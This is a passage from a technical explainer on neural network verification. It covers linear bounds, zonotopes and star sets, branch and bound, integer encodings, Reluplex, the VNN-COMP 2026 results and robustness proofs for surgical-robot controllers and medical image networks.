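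The remaining error comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU. The gap is widest at z = 0, where it equals −u·l/(u − l). This is 1 per unit when l = −2 and u = 2, and about 0.08 when l = −0.1 and u = 0.5. As Everett notes, relaxations of this kind become looser as the input region grows, so a proof about small sensor errors is often much easier than one about the whole operating envelope.

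### Lines below, and how to choose them

A lower limit on the output requires a line below the ReLU. Any line of the form

ReLU(z) ≥ αz, with α between 0 and 1,

will do. Where z is positive, αz is at most z. Where z is negative, αz is zero or less. The choice of α affects how tight the result is but never whether it is correct.

For the example, using the same slope for both units gives

y ≥ αa + αb = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α.

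A slope of 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. A slope of 1 gives only y ≥ −2, which doesn't rule out the instrument retreating at 2 mm/s, even though this network never commands a retreat.

The best slope depends on the region and on the property. For example, if x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 while x₂ still ranges from −1 to 1, both units remain unstable. A slope of 0 again gives y ≥ 0, but a slope of 1 gives y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ 1, and 1 is now the true minimum.

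Early methods chose the lower line's slope by a fixed rule. Fast-Lin, for example, gave it the same slope as the upper line, u/(u − l), which leads to y ≥ x₁ ≥ −1 in the original region. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets the two slopes differ. CROWN sets the lower slope α to 1 when u is at least as large as −l and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. On two large image networks, this change let the method certify perturbations 19% to 26% larger.

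DeepPoly, the method of Singh and colleagues, also picks the line with the smaller area. It differs from CROWN only when u = −l, as in the example, where DeepPoly chooses 0 and obtains the exact limit, while CROWN chooses 1 and obtains −2. In practice, a verifier can also compute the interval limits and keep whichever is tighter.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, next chose the slopes by optimisation. Their method, α-CROWN, adjusts every α using gradients to tighten the final bound, much as training uses gradients to reduce a network's error. In the example, the lower bound is −2α, so it improves by 2 for each unit that α falls. If α starts at 1 and the step size is 0.25, the first step moves α to 0.5 and the bound to −1. The second moves α to 0 and the bound to 0. A third step would make α negative, which is not allowed, so the method resets it to 0.

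Since every α between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, the verifier can stop tuning at any time. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case with no tuning steps, and says each step requires one full backward pass through the network. Tuned linear bounds are a core part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

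The tightest convex shape around an unstable ReLU is a triangle, bounded by the upper line and the two lower lines with slopes 0 and 1. A verifier that keeps the triangle for every unit can find the best resulting bound by linear programming, a standard way to optimise a linear formula under linear constraints. Xu's group note that with the same limits l and u, perfectly tuned slopes give the same bound as the linear program. Tuning can do better when it also tightens l and u in earlier layers, which the linear program treats as fixed. But neither tuning nor linear programming can improve on y ≤ 3 in the example, because the lower lines don't affect that bound and l and u are already exact for each unit. Getting below 3 requires treating the two units jointly or splitting the problem into cases.

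### Working backwards through several layers

In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and replaces each layer with its bounds until only the inputs remain. CROWN and DeepPoly both use this method, called backward substitution. To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse.

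The full network in the DeepPoly example has a second layer of ReLUs. Write p = ReLU(a) and q = ReLU(b), so that y = p + q, and let d = p − q. The network then has two outputs, which can stand for the scores of two tissue labels:

s₁ = ReLU(y) + ReLU(d) + 1,  s₂ = ReLU(d).

To find an upper limit on s₁, the verifier first bounds y and d by the method already described and gets 0 to 3 for y and −2 to 2 for d. The first of the new units is therefore always on, and the second is unstable with the upper line 0.5d + 1. The substitution then runs as follows:

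1. Replace the second layer's ReLUs: s₁ ≤ y + (0.5d + 1) + 1 = y + 0.5d + 2.
2. Write y and d in terms of p and q: s₁ ≤ 1.5p + 0.5q + 2.
3. Replace the first layer's ReLUs, whose coefficients are both positive: s₁ ≤ 1.5(0.5a + 1) + 0.5(0.5b + 1) + 2 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 4.
4. Write a and b in terms of the inputs: s₁ ≤ x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4.
5. Put in the largest inputs: s₁ ≤ 5.5.

Interval propagation gives 7, and the true maximum is 5.

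The more useful question is whether the network always prefers the first label. Bounding each score separately does not answer it, because s₁ is at least 1 and s₂ can be as high as 2. But if the verifier subtracts the scores first, the shared term ReLU(d) cancels:

s₁ − s₂ = ReLU(y) + 1 ≥ 1.

The network therefore chooses the first label for every input in the region. Zhang and colleagues recommend the same method for classifiers in general, with the verifier building the difference between two scores into the last layer's weights and then bounding that difference directly.

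The amount of computation attributed to backward substitution depends on whether the work of finding l and u is included. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares a single run to a gradient pass in ordinary training, which takes little computation. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) includes the work of finding l and u, and says backward substitution takes considerably more computation than a training pass. Training usually starts its backward pass only from the last layer, which tends to be small. To get tight limits for every ReLU, a verifier has to start a substitution from every layer, and the middle layers of an image network can contain orders of magnitude more units than the last one. For a network with m layers of n units each, Zhang's group put the total work on the order of m²n³, so doubling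 the number of layers makes the calculation about four times as long, and doubling the width makes it about eight times as long. Using interval limits for the inner layers saves time but makes the final bound looser.

The method also works for functions other than the ReLU, as long as the verifier can find a line above and a line below. Some controllers use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that keeps outputs between −1 and 1. For positive inputs, tanh bends downwards, so a tangent lies above it and a line through the two end points lies below. For negative inputs, the positions are reversed. Zhang's group found that curved functions added only about 20% to the computing time. Li's group describe a tool that also handles sines, products and quotients, so the formula it bounds can include the geometry of a robot arm as well as the network that controls it.

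### Zonotopes and star sets

Other verifiers move forwards through the network, as interval propagation does, but describe the possible values by a more informative shape than a box.

A zonotope is a set described by a centre and a list of shared variables, each ranging independently from −1 to 1. In the example, the two inputs are such variables, x₁ = β₁ and x₂ = β₂. The verifier stores a as β₁ + β₂ and b as β₁ − β₂, which preserves their dependence on the same inputs. A box would store only the range of each, −2 to 2.

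At an unstable ReLU, the zonotope method encloses the graph between two parallel lines. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give the formula, which they take from earlier work. The middle line has slope u/(u − l) and is −u·l/(2(u − l)) high at z = 0, and the error on either side of it is at most −u·l/(2(u − l)). With l = −2 and u = 2, the slope is 0.5 and the other two numbers are also 0.5. Each ReLU needs a new variable for its own error:

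ReLU(a) = 0.5(β₁ + β₂) + 0.5 + 0.5β₃,
ReLU(b) = 0.5(β₁ − β₂) + 0.5 + 0.5β₄.

Adding the two lines makes β₂ cancel:

y = β₁ + 1 + 0.5β₃ + 0.5β₄, so −1 ≤ y ≤ 3.

The upper limit matches the one from linear relaxation, but the lower limit is worse than the interval result because the lower of the two parallel lines goes below zero. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepZ, a verifier that uses approximations of this general kind for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks.

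A star set also describes its points by shared variables, but it can place linear constraints on them. The verifier can therefore keep the complete triangle around an unstable ReLU. For the first unit, it adds a variable p with three constraints:

p ≥ 0,  p ≥ a,  p ≤ 0.5a + 1.

It does the same for the second unit and then solves two small linear programs to find the lowest and highest values of y. This gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 3, which combines the best limits so far without having to choose a slope. However, solving each linear program takes longer than adding up the coefficients of a zonotope.

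Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, compared the two shapes on 45 small networks designed to prevent collisions between aircraft, using two safety properties:

| Method | Networks proved safe, first property | Time | Networks proved safe, second property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 2 | 3 s | 1 | 5 s |
| Approximate star set | 29 | 52 s | 32 | 19 s |

An exact version of the star method splits the set whenever a ReLU could be either on or off. It settled both properties for all 45 networks, taking 1,371 seconds for the first property and 470 for the second. Each such ReLU can double the number of pieces, so the exact version becomes impractical for large networks.

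Star sets did better in the comparison partly because the aircraft properties cover large input regions. Tran and colleagues consider zonotopes more suitable for very small regions, such as those in robustness proofs, where few units are unstable and the approximation errors stay small. A verifier for a surgical controller might use a star set to check a speed limit over the whole operating range and a zonotope to check the effect of sensor noise at one reading.

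### A robustness proof

Over a small region, some of the approximation can disappear altogether. Suppose the readings are x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0, for which the example network commands 0.4 mm/s, and each reading may be wrong by up to ε = 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and both a and b lie between 0 and 0.4. Neither can be negative, so both units stay on for the whole region and

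y = a + b = 2x₁, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

This result is exact and proves that sensor errors of this size change the speed by at most 0.2 mm/s. Interval propagation also shows that both units are on, but it adds the ranges of a and b as if they were independent and gets 0 to 0.8, which would allow a change of 0.4 mm/s. Linear bounds therefore prove a tolerance of 0.2 mm/s, while intervals leave it undecided, although both methods use the same information about each unit.

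### Finding the robustness radius

A manufacturer may instead want to know how large a sensor error the controller can tolerate, which means finding the robustness radius. There is no simple formula for this radius because l, u and the lines built from them all change with ε. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the verifier repeatedly, trying a larger ε when the proof succeeds and a smaller one when it fails.

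Take the same readings, (0.2, 0), and a tolerance of 0.3 mm/s, so that the speed must stay between 0.1 and 0.7. For ε above 0.1 the units become unstable, and the linear upper bound works out as y ≤ 0.3 + 3ε. A search that halves the remaining range each time goes like this:

| ε | Linear upper bound on y | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | proved |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | undecided |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | undecided |
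| 0.125 | 0.675 | proved |
| 0.1375 | 0.7125 | undecided |

After five queries, the verifier has certified a radius of 0.125. Further queries bring the radius close to 0.133, where 0.3 + 3ε reaches 0.7. The lower limit on the speed, 0.4 − 2ε, stays above 0.1 in every successful query, so it does not restrict the radius.

The network tolerates errors up to 0.15, so the certified figure is about 11% too low. An engineer who sees only the certified figure cannot tell how much of the shortfall is due to the network and how much to the verifier. Searching for counterexamples gives an upper limit on the true radius. For instance, the input (0.36, 0) produces 0.72 mm/s, so the true radius is less than 0.16. If the upper limit is close to the certified radius, a better verifier could raise the certified radius only slightly.

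For a classifier, the search runs separately for each rival label, and the smallest result is the radius. Each search may take ten or more queries, so tools for this task depend on fast bounds, even if slower methods would give a slightly larger radius per query.

### A cheaper estimate from the Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant gives a radius without any search. It is a number L that limits how fast the output can change anywhere:

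|f(x') − f(x)| ≤ L·‖x' − x‖.

If the network has Lipschitz constant L, its output changes by at most the tolerance δ as long as ‖x' − x‖ is at most δ/L. The certified radius δ/L therefore holds for every input x.

The easiest way to find such a number is to multiply one factor per layer. When ‖x' − x‖ is the largest change in any single input, a layer's factor is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so its factor is 1. In the example, each hidden unit has weights of either 1 and 1 or 1 and −1, so the hidden layer's factor is 2. The output adds two units with weight 1, so its factor is also 2. The product is L = 4, and for a tolerance of 0.3 mm/s the certified radius is 0.3/4 = 0.075.

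The following table compares the methods at two different readings, again with a tolerance of 0.3 mm/s.

| Readings | Commanded speed | Lipschitz product | Intervals | Linear bounds | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 0.4 mm/s | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.133 | 0.15 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 0 mm/s | 0.075 | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.4 |

At the second reading, both units are off and far from switching on, so fairly large errors don't change the output. The Lipschitz product doesn't reflect this, because it uses the same worst-case rate everywhere, or the cancellation of x₂. The smallest correct Lipschitz constant for the example is 2, which would give a radius of 0.15 at every reading, but finding that constant in a large network requires considering which combinations of units can be on together.

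The difference can determine whether a proof succeeds. If one input unit represents 10 mm, a sensor error of 1 mm corresponds to ε = 0.1. At the first reading, linear bounds prove that the controller tolerates this error, while the Lipschitz product and the intervals do not settle whether it does.

Multiplying the factors becomes less useful as networks get deeper. Ten layers with a factor of 2 each give a product of 1,024, even if the output of the whole network changes far less than that. Zhang's group says bounds based on such products may be very loose because they don't account for how a ReLU behaves.

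A verifier can get a better constant by considering only inputs near the one in question, but it then loses much of the speed advantage. In the same group's experiments on a network that reads handwritten digits, one such method, Fast-Lip, certified an average radius of 0.00264 in 2.17 seconds per image, while CROWN certified 0.00997 in 3.57 seconds. On a larger network for colour photographs, Fast-Lip certified 0.00008 in 20.3 seconds, while CROWN certified 0.00169, about 21 times as much, in 16.7 seconds. The simple product is still useful as a first check on a small controller, because if the radius it certifies already exceeds the sensor's error, no further calculation is needed.

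## How does a verifier reach a definite answer, and for how large a network?

For the example network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both readings between −1 and 1, linear bounds prove that the commanded speed never exceeds 3 mm/s but cannot settle whether it can exceed 2.5 mm/s. A verifier can settle this by splitting the problem into cases in which the bounds are tighter.

### Splitting on the signs

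As before, let a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. Once the sign of a unit's input is fixed, the unit is stable and the verifier doesn't need to approximate it. The verifier starts by splitting on the sign of a.

If a ≤ 0, the first unit outputs zero, so y = ReLU(b). Since b is at most 2, y is too, and this case needs no further work.

If a ≥ 0, the first unit outputs a. The second is still unstable, and its upper line gives y ≤ a + 0.5b + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can be as high as 3. The verifier therefore splits this case again, on the sign of b:

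- If b ≥ 0, then y = a + b = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
- If b ≤ 0, then y = a ≤ 2.

Every input belongs to at least one of the three cases, so the speed never exceeds 2 mm/s and the limit of 2.5 mm/s holds. Disproving the limit of 1.5 mm/s requires no splitting, because the speed exceeds it at the input (1, 0).

The general method is branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole input region, and repeats these steps:

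1. Take a case from the list and compute bounds on the output.
2. If the bounds prove the property for that case, discard it.
3. If they do not, search the case for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
4. Otherwise, split the case in two and add both parts to the list.

An empty list means that the property holds. A ReLU network with n unstable units needs at most 2ⁿ cases, because fixing every unit's sign makes the network linear, and linear programming then gives its exact maximum. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks. With a smooth function such as tanh, splitting brings the pieces closer to straight lines but never makes them straight, so it may go on forever if the true maximum equals the limit.

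A verifier can split the input region instead of the signs. In the example, it can cut the square of possible readings into three boxes. Where x₁ is negative, the linear bound on y is 4/3. Where x₁ is positive, cutting at x₂ = 0 makes one of the two units stable in each half, and the bound is 2.5 in both. These bounds also prove the limit, but only just. Proving a limit of 2.1 mm/s would take more boxes. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Halving each of five ranges once gives 32 boxes, but halving the range of every pixel in a tiny image gives more boxes than any computer could process.

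### Using the conditions of each case

The bounds for a case are tighter if the verifier uses the case's conditions to compute them. In the case where a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, for example, the speed is 2x₁. If the verifier uses only the original range of x₁, it gets a lower limit of −2 mm/s, which means the instrument might retreat. But a and b add up to 2x₁, so the speed cannot be negative in this case.

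A linear program takes the conditions into account automatically, but solving one for each of thousands of cases is slow. β-CROWN instead adds the conditions to the bound with adjustable weights. Because a and b are zero or more in this case, subtracting any non-negative multiple of them can only lower the result:

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁a − β₂b, for any β₁ ≥ 0 and β₂ ≥ 0.

If both weights equal β, the right-hand side is 2(1 − β)x₁. Its minimum is −2 when β = 0, −1 when β = 0.5, and the true minimum, 0, when β = 1. The verifier tunes the weights with gradients, as α-CROWN tunes its slopes, and can stop at any time. The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many cases at once.

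The α,β-CROWN verifier combines both kinds of tuning with branch and bound. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also adds cutting planes, extra linear constraints that tighten the approximation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes another addition, Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case that the bounds have already settled (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The verifier's developers say Clip-and-Verify more than halved the problem size and running time on one class of control problems.

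### The integer encoding

Another way to get a definite answer is to translate the network into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and to hand it to a general-purpose solver. For a ReLU with input z between l and u and output h, the constraints are

h ≥ z,  h ≥ 0,  h ≤ z − l(1 − d),  h ≤ u·d,  with d equal to 0 or 1.

The variable d records whether the unit is on, and the encoding is exact in both cases. If d = 1, the third constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. If d = 0, the fourth becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0.

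The solver first lets d take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then allow h to be at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the same upper line as in linear relaxation. In the example, the solver's first answer is again 3 mm/s, for instance at the reading (1, 0) with d = 0.75 for both units. Since 0.75 is not a whole number, the solver considers d = 0 and d = 1 separately and arrives at the same three cases as before.

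The encoding works much better when l and u are tight. If the only known bounds on a and b were −10 and 10, the first answer would be 11 mm/s instead of 3. α,β-CROWN, which uses an integer encoding for smaller networks, therefore first computes l and u with α-CROWN.

### Reluplex and Marabou

A verifier that splits on every unit in advance is practical only for very small networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Reluplex* that the dedicated tools of the time could handle, for example, a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Their method, Reluplex ("ReLU with Simplex"), postpones splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints.

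Reluplex searches for a counterexample. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the unit's input and one for its output, and at first allows pairs of values that do not satisfy the ReLU function. It then repeatedly picks a variable that is outside its limits, or a pair that does not satisfy the function, and corrects it.

In a simplified run on the example, let p and q be the outputs of the two units, and suppose the method is searching for a speed above 1.5 mm/s. All variables start at zero, so the speed is too low, and the method raises p to 1.5. Now p no longer matches its input a, which is still zero. The method then changes the readings to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, which sets a to 1.5 but also sets b to 0.5, so it raises q to 0.5. Both outputs now match their inputs and the speed is 2 mm/s, so the method has found a counterexample, (1, 0.5), without splitting.

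If the search is for a speed above 2.5 mm/s, every correction creates a new mismatch. When corrections to the same ReLU keep failing, the method assumes that the unit is on and continues, then tries the off case if this leads to a contradiction. It reports that the property holds only after every branch ends in a contradiction. In the experiments by Katz and colleagues, many ReLUs never needed splitting, which reduced the search space by a factor of ten or more.

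Marabou, the verifier that Attala's group used, is the successor to Reluplex. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists it among more than a dozen available verifiers. Marabou did not compete in 2026, although its developers contributed a set of test problems. The 2026 entrant with the most similar approach was NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, which also learns from contradictions. When a combination of signs turns out to be impossible, NeuralSAT records the reason and avoids that combination in other branches.

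### Why no method is always fast

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Finding a counterexample is in NP because a computer can check one by running the network. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists.

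The hardness can be seen by translating a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, each clause has the form "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

ReLU(r − p − q)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let the first output of the network be 1 minus the sum of all such units, so that it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs of a network can also be fractions, and a second output has to exclude these. For each variable, it adds

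ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1),

which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second output at most 0. A verifier that answered every such question quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used a translation like this to create 100 test problems with known answers for the 2026 competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe. The problems had between 2 and 100 variables. For c clauses and v variables, the network has c + 2v hidden units, the same number as in the construction above. Four verifiers solved all 100 problems within the time limit, so some moderately large problems can be solved despite NP-completeness. But NP-completeness does mean that a manufacturer cannot know from a network's size alone how long a proof will take.

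### Undecided units

The number of unstable units is a better guide to verification time than the total number of units or weights. If a verifier could process 100,000 cases per second, 30 unstable units would take at most about three hours, while 60 could take 365,000 years. Good bounds usually let the verifier settle large groups of cases together, so actual times are often far shorter. A stable unit adds no cases, which is why the small region around the reading (0.2, 0) needed no splitting.

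Two networks can even compute the same function and differ in difficulty. Suppose a unit's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so that the unit is always on. A designer could replace it with

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

The result is the same for every z, but the network now has two unstable units in place of a stable one. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built ReluSplitter, a tool that systematically rewrites networks to make stable units unstable. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 120 problems in a set of original and rewritten networks, while NeuralSAT settled 108 and the French verifier PyRAT settled 94. These totals combine both kinds of network, so they don't show how much the rewriting slowed each tool.

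A manufacturer can reduce the number of unstable units by verifying smaller input regions, using fewer units, or training the network so that its units stay clearly on or off, which is one effect of certified training.

### The aircraft networks

The best-known test of these methods uses networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers trained 45 networks for the prototype, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and computes a score for each of five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

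Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never when that aircraft is close and on a collision course. These networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods had handled. The properties are similar to those a surgical robot needs. They cover large regions of states rather than the neighbourhood of one reading, and they specify which commands the network must or must not give in a physical situation.

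The standard version of the test has ten properties. Verifiers check the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 queries. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, the competition allowed 116 seconds per query. Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all 186 queries, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. PyRAT took less than three seconds for most queries. On one of the harder queries, PyRAT took 25.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 3.87 seconds.

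Faster hardware accounts for part of this improvement, and developers have had nine years to tune their tools to these particular networks, but splitting clearly helps too. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately basic verifier, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs. The other 85 properties are true, but a manufacturer using only linear bounds could not have proved them.

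### A common language for properties

Verifiers can only be compared if they answer the same questions. Most of them read the network from a file in the ONNX format and the property from a file in a language called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample rather than the property itself. For the limit of 2.5 mm/s, it would contain

−1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1,  −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1,  y > 2.5.

"Unsat" means that no numbers satisfy these conditions, so the property holds. "Sat" means that the verifier has found a counterexample. An engineer who writes y ≤ 2.5 by mistake will get "sat" for a safe network.

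The first version of the VNN-LIB language had no precise grammar, so different tools could read the same file slightly differently. It also could not express some useful properties. To compare a taxiing controller's output with a formula in its inputs, one team had to add connections to the network that carried the inputs through to the output. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one property.

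The last of these makes it easier to state monotonicity properties, such as the rule that relates glucose readings to insulin doses. The 2026 competition included 50 queries on ACAS Xu networks, named "monotonic" and available only in the new version. Four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50, which shows that current tools can handle questions of this form. The counterexamples don't indicate a fault in the aircraft system, which nobody designed to be monotonic. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the 50 queries in a companion set named "isomorphic", so the tools can also produce proofs about more than one network.

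### The 2026 competition

Researchers have held the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year since 2020. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits in one set of queries normally total at most six hours. A verifier gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none if it gives no answer, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Finishing early earns no extra points.

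The organisers rescale the points so that the best verifier on each set gets 100. A set of 12 queries therefore counts as much as one of 1,080. The regular track consisted of the 24 sets that at least half of the participants had voted for, so the highest possible score was 2,400. Together, these sets had 3,373 queries on 467 networks.

| Verifier | Institution | Score | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
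| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and partners | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
| vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | CEA-List, Université Paris-Saclay | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | 1149.5 | 1,991 |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | 665.3 | 1,551 |

The winner settled 94% of the queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This percentage depends heavily on which problems people submitted. Almost a third of the queries came from one set about small text classifiers, and the winner settled all of those queries. Without that set, it settled 91%. Other sets contain only problems that simpler methods had failed to solve, which lowers the percentage.

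The results also reflect expert use, because developers may choose different settings for each set of queries. The organisers want to reduce this tuning in future. Kaulen intended SuperSimple partly to indicate what someone without specialist knowledge could achieve, and it settled 46% of the queries.

The field is growing quickly. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven verifiers on 16 regular sets. The 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, did not exist then. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who helps organise the competition, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines most of the methods described so far: linear bounds with tuned slopes, zonotopes, star sets, the integer encoding, and branch and bound on a GPU. Its developers think the last of these may be new.

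The organisers recorded no wrong answers from vibecheck, but testing cannot rule out an error that none of the queries exposed.

### Why a bigger network can be easier

The largest network in the competition, VGGNet16, classifies photographs and has 138 million weights. The winning verifier proved all 18 properties in the VGGNet16 set, but settled only 123 of 200 queries on two image networks with around 70,000 weights.

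| Set of queries | Weights per network | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
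| VGGNet16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The properties explain much of the difference. Some VGGNet16 properties allow only one pixel to change. Each unit in the first layer takes input from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, so a single pixel affects at most 576 of that layer's roughly 3.2 million units. The rest have fixed values and are therefore stable. The change spreads in later layers, but a small change rarely moves a unit across zero. Other properties allow all 150,528 inputs to change, and the number of unstable units then depends on the size of the permitted change.

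The smaller image networks are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and calculate how much weight to give each patch when processing the others. This involves multiplying computed values by each other and applying exponentials, so the verifier must approximate curved functions that don't split into "on" and "off" cases. The queries for these networks also allow every pixel to change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range.

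The selection of queries also matters. The team that submitted the transformers removed the images that an ordinary CROWN-like method could easily verify and allowed 100 seconds per remaining image. The 18 VGGNet16 queries shared six hours, an average of 20 minutes each. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. However, the team had also removed most images with counterexamples and warns that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers, so ACT's result needs independent confirmation.

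The number of weights matters much less when a network has very few inputs. Five verifiers settled all 32 queries about lattice networks, which have up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, because a verifier can cut a two-dimensional region into small boxes. The drone controller has only 275 weights, but just two verifiers settled all 80 of its queries, and the next best settled nine. Those queries concern stability, meaning whether the drone settles down after a disturbance. The properties a manufacturer wants to prove can therefore determine the choice of verifier even when the network is tiny.

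A network that steers an instrument from ten readings is closer to ACAS Xu than to VGGNet16. If it has a few hundred ReLUs rather than many thousands, it is reasonable to expect a complete answer within minutes for a property of the network alone, such as "never advances near the wall". For a network that reads endoscope images, a verifier may still produce proofs that cover small changes to one image, but the competition results do not establish a general size limit below which such proofs succeed.

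### No medical robot in the test set

None of the regular sets comes from a medical robot. Their subjects include aircraft, drones, power grids, databases, malware, traffic signs and photographs. The organisers have not yet published descriptions of the six sets in the extended track, but names such as "adaptive cruise control" suggest they cover cars and aircraft rather than surgery.

The nearest medical example is the set of text classifiers. Some of its 1,080 queries check whether a network that sorts questions put to a medical chatbot still recognises a question after changes in spelling or wording. The robotics examples include recognising objects indoors from a slightly moved camera and keeping simulated machines within safe states. These tasks may resemble parts of a surgical system, but surgeons did not set their input regions or limits.

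The verification competition VNN-COMP invites anyone to propose problems from real applications. A proposal needs the networks, the properties in VNN-LIB format and a program that generates new queries from a random seed. A maker of surgical robots could submit a controller and see how 13 verifiers perform on it, but the company would have to make the network public.

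## What can be guaranteed for networks that read medical images?

A network that steers an instrument may have ten inputs, each with a physical meaning and a known range. A network that reads a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel colour endoscope image has about 6.2 million inputs, each of which means little on its own. An engineer can write "the distance is at most 2.5 mm" as an inequality, but nobody has a formula that defines "a kidney is visible" in terms of pixel values.

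A box around all kidney pictures does not work either, because it also contains every mixture of their pixels, and most of these mixtures show nothing recognisable. Most proofs about image networks therefore start from one picture x, which a person has labelled, and cover small changes to its pixels. This is called local robustness, and it relies on the changes being too small to alter what the picture shows. The proof does not cover the next patient's picture. If the network mislabels x, the proof only shows that it mislabels all the slightly changed pictures too.

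### Noise, light, smoke and blood

A typical proof lets every pixel change independently by up to ε, often between 1/255 and 8/255 of the brightness range. Since 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary image file, these changes resemble a camera's electronic noise. Changes in an operating room are often larger but more uniform across pixels. For example, a lamp that brightens the picture by a tenth of the range shifts every pixel by the same amount, about 25 steps.

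This order can make verification easier. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, write a changed picture as

x' = x + λ₁n₁ + … + λᵣnᵣ,

where each n is a fixed pattern and each λ is an unknown number between two limits. A uniform brightening needs only one pattern, so the input region has a single dimension however many pixels the picture has. A verifier can add the formula to the front of the network as an extra layer and cut the range of λ₁ into short pieces. A proof about a large change in lighting may therefore be easier than one about much smaller independent noise. Star sets suit such regions well, and Tran and colleagues describe a version, ImageStar, whose centre and directions are whole pictures. But the proof is only as realistic as the pattern. The lamp on an endoscope brightens near tissue more than distant tissue,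 and very bright pixels saturate.

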